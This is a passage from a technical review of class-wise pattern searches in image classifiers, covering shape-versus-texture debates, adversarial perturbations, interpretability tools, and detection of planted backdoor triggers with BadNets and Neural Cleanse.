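A simpler explanation is the canvas. A pattern can show three acorns only if its canvas does, and the confidently recognised photographs used as canvases may well be the ones with several. ResNet-50 also averages its last feature maps over all positions before it computes the class scores. An extra acorn almost anywhere in the picture can therefore raise the score, so the network has little need to memorise positions. White canvases would test the conjecture better, because repeated objects on them could not come from a photograph.

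### Patterns during training

Zhao and colleagues also ran the search on a CIFAR-10 network at five stages of its training. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Epoch | Test accuracy | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | Simple horizontal or vertical lines |
| 5 | 52% | Connections between the lines |
| 10 | 69% | Simple object shapes |
| 50 | 79% | Fine-grained shapes |
| 100 | 94% | Fine-grained shapes |

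This order is plausible, and the canvas alone can't easily explain it, since a photograph of a deer shows the same deer at every stage. But the researchers report only the network's accuracy at each stage, not the predictive power of the patterns, so the lines at epoch 3 could be what the network has learned or what remains when the search finds no pattern that works.

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tracked the same development inside a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They gave the network pairs of images with the same object shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different objects. If a unit responds similarly to both images in a same-shape pair, it probably carries information about shape. By this measure, shape information grew during training while texture information shrank, and the network acquired most of its shape information in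 the first few epochs.

That is far fewer epochs than in the CIFAR-10 series, but ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images, so four epochs there involve about as many images as 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. Both studies found that shape information increases with training, but they differ on what dominates at the end. Islam and colleagues attributed 349 of the 2,048 units in the trained network's last stage to shape and 692 to texture, whereas Zhao and colleagues see the patterns from trained networks as resembling shapes.

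The unit counts should also be interpreted carefully. Islam and colleagues applied the same measure to a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and still attributed 276 units to shape. Such a network cannot follow the outline of a whole object, so the measure must also count short pieces of contour as shape.

### Robust and non-robust training data

The most informative comparison is between four CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. Two were trained on altered datasets from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019).

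Ilyas and colleagues call any number computed from an image a feature. For a problem with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst small change allowed to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

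Suppose one feature has an average of 0.8 and the adversary can lower it by 0.3. The feature is robust because it is still useful at 0.5. A second feature is useful, with an average of 0.4, but it is not robust because the adversary can lower that average by 1, to −0.6, and the feature then indicates the wrong class.

Nobody can list a deep network's robust features and delete the rest from a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network that already relied mainly on robust features because of its adversarial training. This training alters each image within a small limit to raise the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly.

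To build the robust dataset, they took each training image $x$ and a second training image chosen at random. They changed the second image in 1,000 small steps to minimise

$$\lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

where $x_r$ is the image being changed and $g$ gives the responses in the network's last layer before the class scores. The finished image received the label of $x$. Whatever the adversarially trained network uses should now match $x$, while everything else comes from a random picture and has no consistent relation to the label.

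The non-robust dataset was made with the same procedure, using an ordinary network as $g$. To a person, its images mostly look like the random starting pictures, so an image labelled "deer" may look like a truck. Yet a network trained on them correctly classified 87.7% of unaltered test images.

The table lists Ilyas and colleagues' accuracies alongside the patterns that Zhao and colleagues found in their own networks, at 10% of the image. The third column gives accuracy when an adversary can change each test image by a distance of up to 0.5.

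| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on perturbed images | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 95.3% | 0% | Object shapes with background noise |
| Non-robust data | 87.7% | 0% | Mostly background noise |
| Robust data | 85.4% | 21.9% | Less noise, but sometimes missing parts |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.9% | Simpler, more densely connected shapes |

The noise in the second row is good evidence that the patterns depend on the network. If all the visible structure came from the canvas, a network trained on non-robust data should also produce deer and airplanes. The result also shows that a network can be fairly accurate without yielding a recognisable pattern. However, Zhao and colleagues found that larger patterns generally contain more noise, so the amount partly depends on the chosen pattern size.

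With the robust data, the "airplane" pattern lost its background noise, but the "deer" pattern lost the animal's entire body. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the robust alteration can remove part of an object's shape, and suggest that networks trained on such data might do poorly in the real world. The drop in accuracy on ordinary images, from 95.3% to 85.4%, suggests that the dataset lacks something useful.

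The missing body is weak evidence of what this network uses, because a pattern need not contain everything the network uses. The network may still respond to a deer's body. The search can also lose the body for reasons unrelated to the training data. When Zhao and colleagues let the search change the canvas's colours, the pattern from a network trained on ordinary data showed only a deer's antlers. Attributing the missing body to the robust dataset would require comparing both networks on the same several deer canvases, then hiding the bodies in real deer photographs to see which network's performance drops more.

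### Why adversarial training gives cleaner patterns

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, independently support the link between adversarial training and shape. They cut photographs into square patches and shuffled them, which destroys the object's overall shape but keeps the texture within each patch. Of the photographs that both networks had classified correctly when intact, an ordinary ResNet-50 still got 58% right after shuffling, and an adversarially trained one got 34%. On black silhouettes, which have no texture, the adversarially trained network did better, with 22% right compared with 4% for the ordinary one.

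Chen and colleagues also found that adversarial training gave the networks smoother filters in the first layer, which blocked pixel-level noise. An isolated pixel then has less influence on the class scores, so the penalty in the mask search can remove it more easily. This could make the patterns cleaner, leaving dense regions, even if the network had no preference for whole objects. Chen and colleagues in fact describe many of the units in these networks as detectors of simple features such as colours and textures. The mechanism is less certain for ResNet-50, because its filters, unlike those of the two older architectures, were not smoother on average over all layers.

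### Do the outlines show that networks rely on shape?

Zhao and colleagues argue that networks tend to remember shapes, because the patterns contain little fine texture. They regard the shapes as class-wise because the search selects the positions, and the textures as specific to the canvas because the search only copies them.

This division follows from the method, so it can't show what the network relies on. The search can keep or drop a patch of fur, but it can't invent a more effective fur texture or spread the fur over the background. It can, though, draw almost any outline by choosing which pixels to keep. Zhao and colleagues reply that the L1 penalty favours small patterns, not shapes, and that textures can be sparse too. They are right about the penalty, but a texture usually needs some area to be recognisable, and the 51 pixels of a 5% CIFAR-10 pattern leave very little room.

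ImageNet images have enough room that the search could select a strip of elephant skin if it worked better than an elephant's outline. But a pattern that keeps most of an acorn includes both its outline and its surface, so it doesn't show which of them drove the prediction. A white canvas can't settle the question either, because it has no texture for the search to select.

Judging shapes by eye is also a problem, especially when the viewer knows the class. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept the 5% of each CIFAR-10 picture's pixels that best preserved a network's confidence and set the rest to a uniform value. The networks classified these remnants about as accurately as the full pictures, but four people who saw them without labels named the right class only 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

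Class-wise patterns may be easier to recognise because they have to work on many backgrounds, but Zhao and colleagues do not report testing this. A simple test would be to show people the patterns without the class names and count the correct answers.

### The dispute over texture

The shape claim appears to contradict a well-known finding. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time, while people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time.

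Part of the contradiction comes from how texture is defined. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of similar objects as a texture, so one bottle has a shape but many bottles side by side form a "bottle texture". By that definition, the ImageNet patterns with several acorns or ants could be evidence for texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to the experiment itself. The texture images also carried colour and pieces of contour, and the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have pushed them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept:

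| What the alteration suppressed | ResNet-50 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shape (shuffled 3-by-3 grid) | 83% | 97% |
| Local shape (shuffled 6-by-6 grid) | 28% | 76% |
| Texture (smoothing that preserves edges) | 80% | 98% |
| Colour (greyscale) | 92% | 100% |

They conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as parts and short contours. This fits the fragmentary outlines in many class-wise patterns better than either "texture" or "whole objects" does. It also suggests that the word "shape" has covered two different things, local contours and the whole outline. *The Shape of Events* (2026) makes the same distinction. It tested a network that had learned to favour shape from artificially restyled pictures, and found that shuffling image patches affected this network about as much as it affected an ordinary one. A network can evidently favour shape when shape and texture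 conflict without relying more on the whole outline.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the original mixed images are hard to recognise. With cleaner images of shapes and textures, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, almost exactly neutral. Adversarial training did not significantly change the preference on these images, although it had seemed to strongly increase the preference for shape on the original ones. This weakens one argument that the tidy patterns of adversarially trained networks show reliance on shape, but it does not undermine Chen and colleagues' silhouette results.

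The newest reply goes back towards texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. They measured the damage with fixed, hand-designed image features, using the ratio $J$ of the spread between classes to the spread within them:

$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

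If an alteration lowers $J$ from 2 to 1, the damage is 0.5. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring the image, which suppresses texture, than from bending it, which distorts shape.

The objection is a good one, but Jiang and colleagues also replaced Burgert and colleagues' alterations. They replaced smoothing, which largely preserved edges, with a blur that softens them, and shuffling, which cuts contours, with bending, which keeps them connected. Even at one setting where they had not matched the damage, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under bending. The choice of alterations may therefore explain much of the reversal.

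### What the patterns can add

These experiments measure which cue determines the prediction when two conflict, or how much accuracy a network loses without one. Class-wise patterns show what is enough to make a network predict a class when the picture shows something else. A network could depend mostly on texture for ordinary photographs and still respond to a strong outline.

Zhao and colleagues report similar average predictive power for all their types of canvas, including the white one, on both datasets. A ResNet-50 therefore doesn't need the colours or surface texture of the target class to predict it, which rules out an extreme version of the texture hypothesis. It does not rule out the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues measured, since their ResNet-50 also chose shape in 22.1% of the answers that matched either shape or texture.

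Researchers could learn more from the patterns by altering them after the search. Shuffling the colours among a pattern's pixels would keep its outline and destroy its texture. Cutting the pattern into small blocks and rearranging them would roughly keep the texture and destroy the outline. If the pattern kept its predictive power after the first change but lost most of it after the second, that network would be relying mostly on the outline. The test would be most useful on ImageNet, because the dispute is about networks trained on large photographs, while the series over training and the four-way comparison both used images of 32 by 32 pixels.

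## Whether the patterns show learned features or weak spots

Zhao and colleagues interpret the patterns as knowledge the network has learned about each class. A sceptic could instead see them as weak spots, combinations of pixels that push the network towards a class although it didn't learn that response from the training data. We would expect a high success rate under either reading, so the success rate alone can't show which is right.

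Zhao and colleagues defend their reading mainly by contrasting the patterns with universal adversarial perturbations. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The canvas is a photograph or a plain white square, and nobody has optimised it to fool the network.
2. The search cannot change the canvas's colours. It can only choose which pixels to keep.
3. A universal perturbation can take any form within its size limit, so the optimiser is free to exploit regions that the network never learned.
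4. The mask search lacks this freedom, so a pattern that works must lie where the network has learned the class well.

The "regions" are parts of the space of all possible images. An early theory of adversarial examples held that this space contains low-probability pockets, groups of images that almost never occur in real data. On this theory, training never corrects the network's answers there, so an attacker can find images that the network misclassifies.

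### Comparison with universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced universal perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Zhao and colleagues computed a version for each class that pushes images towards that class. A perturbation's strength is the most that it may change any colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Method | Share of image altered | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
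|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, strength 8 | 100% | 0.621 | 0.607 |
| Perturbation, strength 16 | 100% | 0.967 | 0.683 |
| Perturbation, strength 32 | 100% | 0.982 | 0.944 |
| Class-wise pattern | 5% | 0.609 | 0.623 |

The patterns look about as strong as the weakest perturbations, but the figures for perturbations are success rates, while those for patterns are predictive power, which is the success rate divided by the network's average accuracy. Converted to success rates, the patterns' 0.609 and 0.623 become roughly 0.57 and 0.47, so even the weakest perturbations did better. However, Zhao and colleagues optimised the CIFAR-10 perturbations on the entire test set, which left no unseen test images to measure them on.

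They put more weight on appearance. They note that the ImageNet perturbations are much more abstract than the patterns, and explain this by saying that the perturbations exploit what the network has not learned. But they also report that the CIFAR-10 perturbations contain structures of the target object. This is a problem for the argument, because a perturbation that exploits unlearned regions has no obvious reason to look like the class.

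### What universal perturbations contain

Two other studies suggest that universal perturbations do contain something the network has learned. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared the raw class scores for a photograph, a perturbation, and the two added together. They measured the correlation between pairs of these score lists, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When they added moderate random noise to a photograph, its scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with the original scores. When they added a perturbation aimed at "sea lion" instead, the correlation with the photograph's scores fell almost to 0, and the combined image's scores followed those of the perturbation.

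They conclude that the perturbation contains features of its own and that the photograph acts like noise. They therefore computed perturbations on unrelated images, and these perturbations worked about as well as those computed on the original training data. The scores show that the perturbation dominates the photograph, but not why. The correlations would look the same if the network responded very strongly to some texture without having learned to.

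Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, came closer to measuring what is learned. They used a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as birds, trucks and fungi. When they cut a universal perturbation into patches and tested each separately, the patches with the highest success rates also looked most like the target class. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect after being shifted sideways or vertically, while perturbations made for a single image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

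Their most useful experiment, adapted from a design by Ilyas and colleagues, gave every training image a random new label and added the universal perturbation for that label. The perturbation was then the only thing in the image consistently related to the label. A new network trained on these images correctly classified 23.2% of ordinary photographs with no perturbation, where guessing would give 10%. With perturbations made separately for each training image, the figure was 74.5%.

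So universal perturbations contain some information that holds for real birds and trucks, which contradicts the claim that they exploit only what the network never learned. But they contain much less of it than perturbations for single images do. When Park and colleagues increased the number of images sharing a perturbation from 16 to 256, the new network's accuracy fell from 34.3% to 19.1%. The perturbations also looked more like the target class as the number of images grew, most clearly from about 64 images upwards.

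On CIFAR-10, the search optimises class-wise patterns over about 1,800 images. A pattern may become recognisable because it has to work on many images, and a recognisable pattern may still contain little of the information the network uses on real photographs.

### Optimising the canvas as well

Zhao and colleagues tested the importance of a fixed canvas by dropping that restriction. They started from a confidently recognised photograph and alternated between five steps that changed the mask and five that changed the canvas's colours. They then cut the pattern down to 5% of the image as usual. They report the predictive power for six classes:

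| Class | Dataset | Fixed canvas | Optimised canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.760 |
| Deer | CIFAR-10 | 0.698 | 0.659 |
| Frog | CIFAR-10 | 0.383 | 0.515 |
| Tabby cat | ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.164 |
| Analog clock | ImageNet | 0.711 | 0.667 |
| Bagel | ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.816 |

On CIFAR-10 the patterns contain object shapes, though sometimes only part of the object. On ImageNet they have no recognisable content, and most of their pixels lie in the four corners. Zhao and colleagues explain that the network has learned the corners least, so the optimiser can lower the loss most effectively there. They take this as confirmation that optimising the canvas draws the search towards weak spots, and that a fixed canvas avoids this.

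The figures don't fit that explanation well. If the corners were the easiest place to lower the loss, the ImageNet patterns should have become stronger, but all three became weaker. The optimiser could also have left the canvas unchanged, so the lowest loss it could reach was no higher than with a fixed canvas. The fall from 0.547 to 0.164 must therefore come from a search that got stuck or from the cut-off. The cut-off is a likely cause, because an optimised canvas can spread its effect thinly over the whole image, and keeping only 5% of the pixels would then remove most of that effect.

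A position near the edge also doesn't show that a region is unlearned. Carter and colleagues looked for small sets of unaltered pixels that were enough for a confident prediction, and on ImageNet these pixels also clustered along the borders. The search method can cause such clusters too. For one CIFAR-10 network, Carter and colleagues traced a cluster along the bottom edge to the way their program broke ties. A faster version of the program also tended to select pixels near the edges of CIFAR-10 images.

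The experiment shows that fixing the colours makes the patterns easier for people to interpret, but not whether it also brings them closer to what the network has learned.

### The mask search is an attack too

A little algebra shows how similar the two methods are. The blending formula can take the form

$$\tilde{x} = x_n + m * (x_c - x_n)$$

which is a clean image plus a change. Park and colleagues compute a universal perturbation $\delta$ for a target class $t$ by solving

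$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x + \delta), t)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss and the average runs over many images. Apart from the L1 penalty, the mask search minimises the same quantity, and it also follows the network's gradient to do so. The methods differ in which changes they allow. A perturbation of strength 8 may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each by at most 8. A 5% pattern changes at most 153 values, but it can change them by up to 255.

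Neither limit concerns what the network has learned. The mask search has less freedom, but there are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels, so it can still find a combination that exploits a quirk. Using real pixels matters less than it seems, since white canvases contain no part of any real object and work about as well on average.

Even with a hard mask, the pasted images are unlike anything in the training data. If training does not correct a network's answers where real data are rare, that should be true for pasted fragments as well as for faint perturbations. This objection is weaker for ImageNet patterns that include a fairly complete acorn or ant, because cluttered photographs also show unrelated objects side by side.

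Zhao and colleagues also have no separate measure of whether a region is well learned. When a pattern makes the network predict "airplane", they infer that it lies where the network has learned airplanes well, but when a perturbation does the same, they infer that it exploits an unlearned region. The observation is the same in both cases, so the different conclusions come entirely from their assumptions about the two searches.

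### Overinterpretation

Even if the premise about real pixels were enough to show that the network has learned the pattern, the pattern might still mean nothing to a person. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image with no recognisable content. In their experiment, people could identify few of the CIFAR-10 images when only 5% of the pixels were left. The method Carter and colleagues used to select those pixels is directly relevant to class-wise patterns.

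Their "sufficient input subsets" resemble Kelly and Chockler's sufficient explanations, except that the pixels must keep the class's probability at or above a chosen threshold, not just keep the label. On CIFAR-10 they hid pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the probability least. At a threshold of 0.99, the remaining subsets covered less than 5% of the image on average. When they kept exactly 5% of every image, the networks were slightly more confident on average than on the full images. When they kept a random 5% instead, accuracy fell to chance.

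For ImageNet, they removed 100 pixels at a time, using the gradient to choose them. An Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels were often outside the object. In an image of a pizza, the pixels followed the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, the pixels were in the sky. Adversarial training did not fix the problem in the CIFAR-10 network they tested.

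The pixels that are enough for one network to classify an image are usually not enough for another. A ResNet-18 classified images with 94.8% accuracy from the 5% of pixels selected for it. A second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start, had 25.8% accuracy on the same pixels. This looks like strong evidence that the patterns are weak spots peculiar to one network.

Carter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the subsets contain real statistical signals in the dataset. They trained new networks on nothing but the 5% subsets of the training images, and these networks classified the matching subsets of test images almost as well as ordinary networks classify full ones. But two of their results suggest another explanation:

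| Network that chose the pixels | New network trained on them | Accuracy on the 5% subsets | Usual accuracy of the new network's design on full images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |

The accuracy of a network trained on 5% of each image's pixels depends on which network chose them. When a better network chose the pixels, a ResNet-20 trained on them did better than ResNet-20s do with full images. This is probably because the choice of pixels reveals the first network's prediction, and the new network learns to recognise it. The retraining results are therefore weaker evidence about the dataset than they appear. Randomly chosen pixels don't reveal a prediction, and networks trained on random 5% subsets still reached about 51% accuracy, so sparse pixels do contain some real signal.

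Class-wise patterns may be less affected by such quirks because they have to work on many pictures, while a sufficient subset only has to work on one. Even so, the networks in this experiment responded confidently to unaltered pixels that neither people nor other networks could use, so taking pixels from a real photograph does not prevent such responses.

Some of the examples don't fit neatly on either side of the dispute, because a class-wise pattern can be both a learned feature and a weak spot. In a picture of a giant panda, the sufficient pixels included bamboo, which probably appears in many of ImageNet's panda photographs. A network that responds to bamboo has learned something true about its training data, but anyone with a picture of bamboo could exploit that response. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence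 research programme on backdoors, similarly found that models often pick up false shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, that an attacker could use much like a planted trigger.

### Copy/paste attacks

If a pattern shows something the network has learned about real objects, pasting a suitable real object onto other pictures should have a similar effect. Researchers call it a copy/paste attack when they insert one natural image into another to cause a misclassification. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) uses such attacks to check explanations. A person studies artificial patches that fool the network, guesses which natural object they resemble, and pastes in photographs of that object. If the network makes the predicted mistake, the guess was probably right.

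*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a program that automates the search. The program first generates ten artificial patches that make the network classify images of a source class as a target class. It then compares the network's internal responses to these patches with its responses to 265,457 natural images and keeps the 300 closest matches, leaving out any image for which the target class is already among the network's ten most likely labels. Finally, it pastes the 300 candidates at random positions onto 50 pictures of the source class and keeps the ten that work best.

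Some results are easy to describe. Pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and parallel lines made it predict spatulas. But most natural patches were weak. Casper and colleagues ran the attack between each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the five classes the network most often confused it with. Only 6.9% of the 50,000 selected patches succeeded at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of control patches cut from the centre of photographs of the target class. When they tried to turn pictures of clothing into traffic-related objects, one patch in 1,000 succeeded at least half the time.

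The average 5% class-wise pattern on ImageNet succeeds on about half of pictures from all other classes, whereas ordinary pieces of a target object rarely override another picture, even one from a similar class. The comparison is rough because Casper and colleagues placed their patches at random, while a class-wise pattern stays in the position the search chose it for. Still, choosing individual pixels seems to add a great deal. The search may be concentrating cues that the network has learned, or it may be adding quirks that no natural patch would contain. Pasting a compact piece of the same canvas, with the same number of pixels in roughly the same place, would show how much the selection adds but not which of these explanations is right.

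### Can people tell what drives the network?

A pattern that reflects a learned feature is still of little use if people misread it. It is hard to check whether they read it correctly on an ordinary network, because nobody knows the correct interpretation. To address this, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 flaws in a ResNet-50. Some made it respond to a pasted patch such as a green star, some to an artistic style applied to the whole image, and some to an ordinary object. For one of the object flaws, they relabelled training photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada".

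They then ran nine tools that generate or select pictures of the features that drive a network towards a class, and showed the results to 1,000 people. Each person chose the planted feature from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time. TABOR, which also optimises a mask but generates its own colours, was among the worst. No tool worked for the artistic styles. The researchers also tested 16 heat-map methods on images that contained the planted patches, and most had trouble beating a simple edge detector.

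These results are a reason not to judge class-wise patterns by eye, but they don't show that the patterns fail. TABOR's poor result may come partly from its freedom to choose colours, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately removed. However, Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly, so finding real flaws may be harder than their test suggests.

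Newer tools do better. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition in which one entry beat the 49% record. The network also contained four secret flaws, each of which made an everyday object trigger the wrong label. Two of the five entries identified all four objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of those two entries ranked written concepts by how much more sensitive the flawed network was to them than an ordinary one. The tools still could not identify the artistic styles.

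*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human viewer with an AI agent. The agent proposes a feature that a model may rely on, generates new pictures of the object with and without that feature, and checks whether the model's scores differ as expected. If they don't, it revises its guess and tests again. On 130 models with planted preferences, the agent's descriptions improved over several rounds and predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents that never checked their conclusions.

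The agent had more trouble when either of two features was enough. It found both features in only one of five such models, compared with four of five models that needed two together, such as a wooden bench on a beach. Li and colleagues think it stopped once it had found one feature that worked. The class-wise search faces the same difficulty with a teapot that the network can recognise by its spout or its handle. But the agent has a clear advantage in that it tests its explanation on pictures of the actual object, whereas predictive power is measured only on pictures of other things.

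### Tests that could separate the two readings

One test is whether a pattern found with one network still works when pasted onto images for an independently trained network. Networks trained on the same data should share the features they learn from it, but mostly not the quirks of their individual weights. Zhao and colleagues found that patterns from ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also worked on networks with a planted backdoor. This is some of their best evidence that the patterns show learned features.

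Transfer between networks isn't decisive evidence of learned features, because weak spots can transfer too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations generalised very well across networks, though they counted any wrong label as a success. Park and colleagues required one particular label and found that universal perturbations transferred much less well than perturbations for single images. A good test would therefore take patterns and perturbations with equal success rates on the original network and measure how much those rates drop on other networks, using several architectures.

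Shifting the pattern takes even less work. A photograph of an airplane still shows an airplane after a three-pixel shift, and standard training on CIFAR-10 includes random shifts for this reason. If the pattern lost most of its effect after such a shift, it would depend on exact alignment, which would be unlikely for a learned object shape. The test would be less informative if the pattern still worked, because universal perturbations also keep some of their effect when shifted.

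The retraining experiment of Park and colleagues would directly test whether the patterns contain information about real objects. A researcher would give random CIFAR-10 images new labels, paste the pattern for the new label onto each image, train a fresh network on the results, and test it on ordinary photographs. Accuracy well above 10% would mean that the patterns do contain such information. The experiment needs many patterns per class, made from different canvases and pasted at varied positions. With only one pattern per class, the network could memorise those 51 pixels, as networks do with backdoor triggers, and a low score would not show that the patterns lack information about real objects.

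Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces one model's "freight car" prediction partly to an internal feature for graffiti. Switching off such misleading features made models rely on them less, with little loss of overall accuracy. If a class-wise pattern for "freight car" contained graffiti, switching off the graffiti feature should also weaken the pattern's effect. This would show that the pattern acts through that feature, but the network could still have come to use the feature without good reason.

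The most direct way to test whether a pattern shows a learned feature is to change the training data. Suppose the pattern for "deer" consists mainly of antlers. A researcher could cover the antlers in all the training photographs, train several new networks, and paste the original pattern onto the same clean images. As a control, the researcher would train other networks on photographs with equally large areas covered elsewhere on the animal. If the pattern was much less effective on the networks that had never seen antlers than on the controls, then it worked because of what networks learn from antlers in the training photographs. If it worked equally well on both groups, the antlers would be incidental to its effect, even if a person could see them clearly in the pattern.

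The reverse experiment adds a cue instead of removing one. Before Casper and colleagues relabelled the fork photographs, a canvas showing a fork should have yielded no strong pattern for "cicada". Afterwards, the search should keep the fork and little else. The network learned this cue only moderately well, classifying about 31% of test images containing a fork as "cicada". That would make it a more realistic check than a bright pasted square that works almost every time.

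## Recovering a planted backdoor trigger

A planted trigger makes it possible to check the class-wise search, because whoever planted it knows its shape, colours and position, and can compare them with the pattern the search returns.

### Ten pixels on CIFAR-10

Zhao and colleagues ran this test with BadNets, the poisoning attack that Gu and colleagues demonstrated on digits and traffic signs. Zhao's team poisoned CIFAR-10 so that a small trigger would make a ResNet-50 predict "airplane". They trained one network with standard data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops and flips the training images, and another without it. They then searched several canvases for patterns covering 1% of the image, or 10 pixels.

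Without augmentation, the recovered triggers very closely matched the planted ones in shape and were only slightly out of place. With augmentation, they differed more in both shape and position. If the trigger is in the image before augmentation, a horizontal flip moves it to the opposite side, and a shift or crop moves it a few pixels or cuts part of it off. The network is therefore trained on triggers in many positions, some of them incomplete, so a recovered trigger can differ from the planted one and still be correct.

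Some of the recovered patterns also contained trigger-like shapes elsewhere in the picture. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned similar shapes from natural images. A simpler explanation is that a convolutional filter that detects the trigger in its usual place will also respond to a copy somewhere else.

To measure strength, the researchers repeated the attack for each of the ten classes. The 10-pixel patterns were highly predictive on the backdoored networks, but patterns of the same size had almost no effect on a clean network. A network can therefore be tested for a backdoor by cutting the mask for every class to 1% and checking whether any pattern still works.

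Zhao and colleagues also tested each network's patterns on the other network, at several sizes. The patterns transferred only from the clean network to the backdoored one. This makes sense because the backdoored network was also trained on ordinary photographs of airplanes, while the clean network was never trained on the trigger. The L1 penalty may explain why even the backdoored network's larger patterns failed to transfer. Once the trigger is enough to produce the classification, adding airplane pixels increases the penalty with little benefit. Failure on a clean network would be a useful sign of a planted trigger, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model rarely has a clean version for comparison.

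The experiment is limited as a test of accuracy because Zhao and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and report no measure of overlap. A fixed canvas also can't supply the trigger's colours unless it already has them in the right places. On a white canvas, for example, the search could recover only the white squares of a black-and-white checkerboard. Like the flaws that Casper and colleagues planted, a trigger is also an easier target than the weaker and more varied cues that a network learns from real airplanes.

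### Neural Cleanse

Security researchers had already used nearly the same search to inspect models from untrusted sources. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Let $\delta_i$ be the smallest change that makes the network assign images from all other classes to class $i$. If somebody has planted a trigger $T_t$ for class $t$, pasting it is one way to make that change, so

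$$\delta_t \leq |T_t| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i$$

The left-hand inequality holds for any trigger that works on all images. The right-hand one is the assumption that the trigger is much smaller than any pattern that would work for a class without a backdoor.

To estimate these sizes, Wang and colleagues blend a pattern $\Delta$ into clean images through a mask and minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f((1-m) * x + m * \Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

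where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y_t$ is the class under suspicion and $x$ is a clean image. As in the class-wise search, each pixel has one mask value for all three colours. But here the optimiser also chooses the colours in $\Delta$. The program adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern keeps succeeding on more than 99% of clean images. The result is roughly the smallest mask that still works almost every time.

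The defender doesn't know which class an attacker chose, so the program runs this search once for every class. A network with ten classes yields ten masks, and if an attacker planted a trigger for one class, that class's mask should be much smaller than the others.

### Deciding when a mask is too small

"Much smaller" needs a definition. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. They take the median of all the mask sizes, calculate how far each size is from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a mask of size $s$ is then

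$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The program flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a network has five classes, with masks of 20, 85, 90, 100 and 130. The median is 90. The distances from it are 70, 5, 0, 10 and 40, and their median is 10, so the denominator is 14.8.

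| Mask size | Distance from the median | Anomaly index | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 4.7 | Yes |
| 85 | 5 | 0.3 | No |
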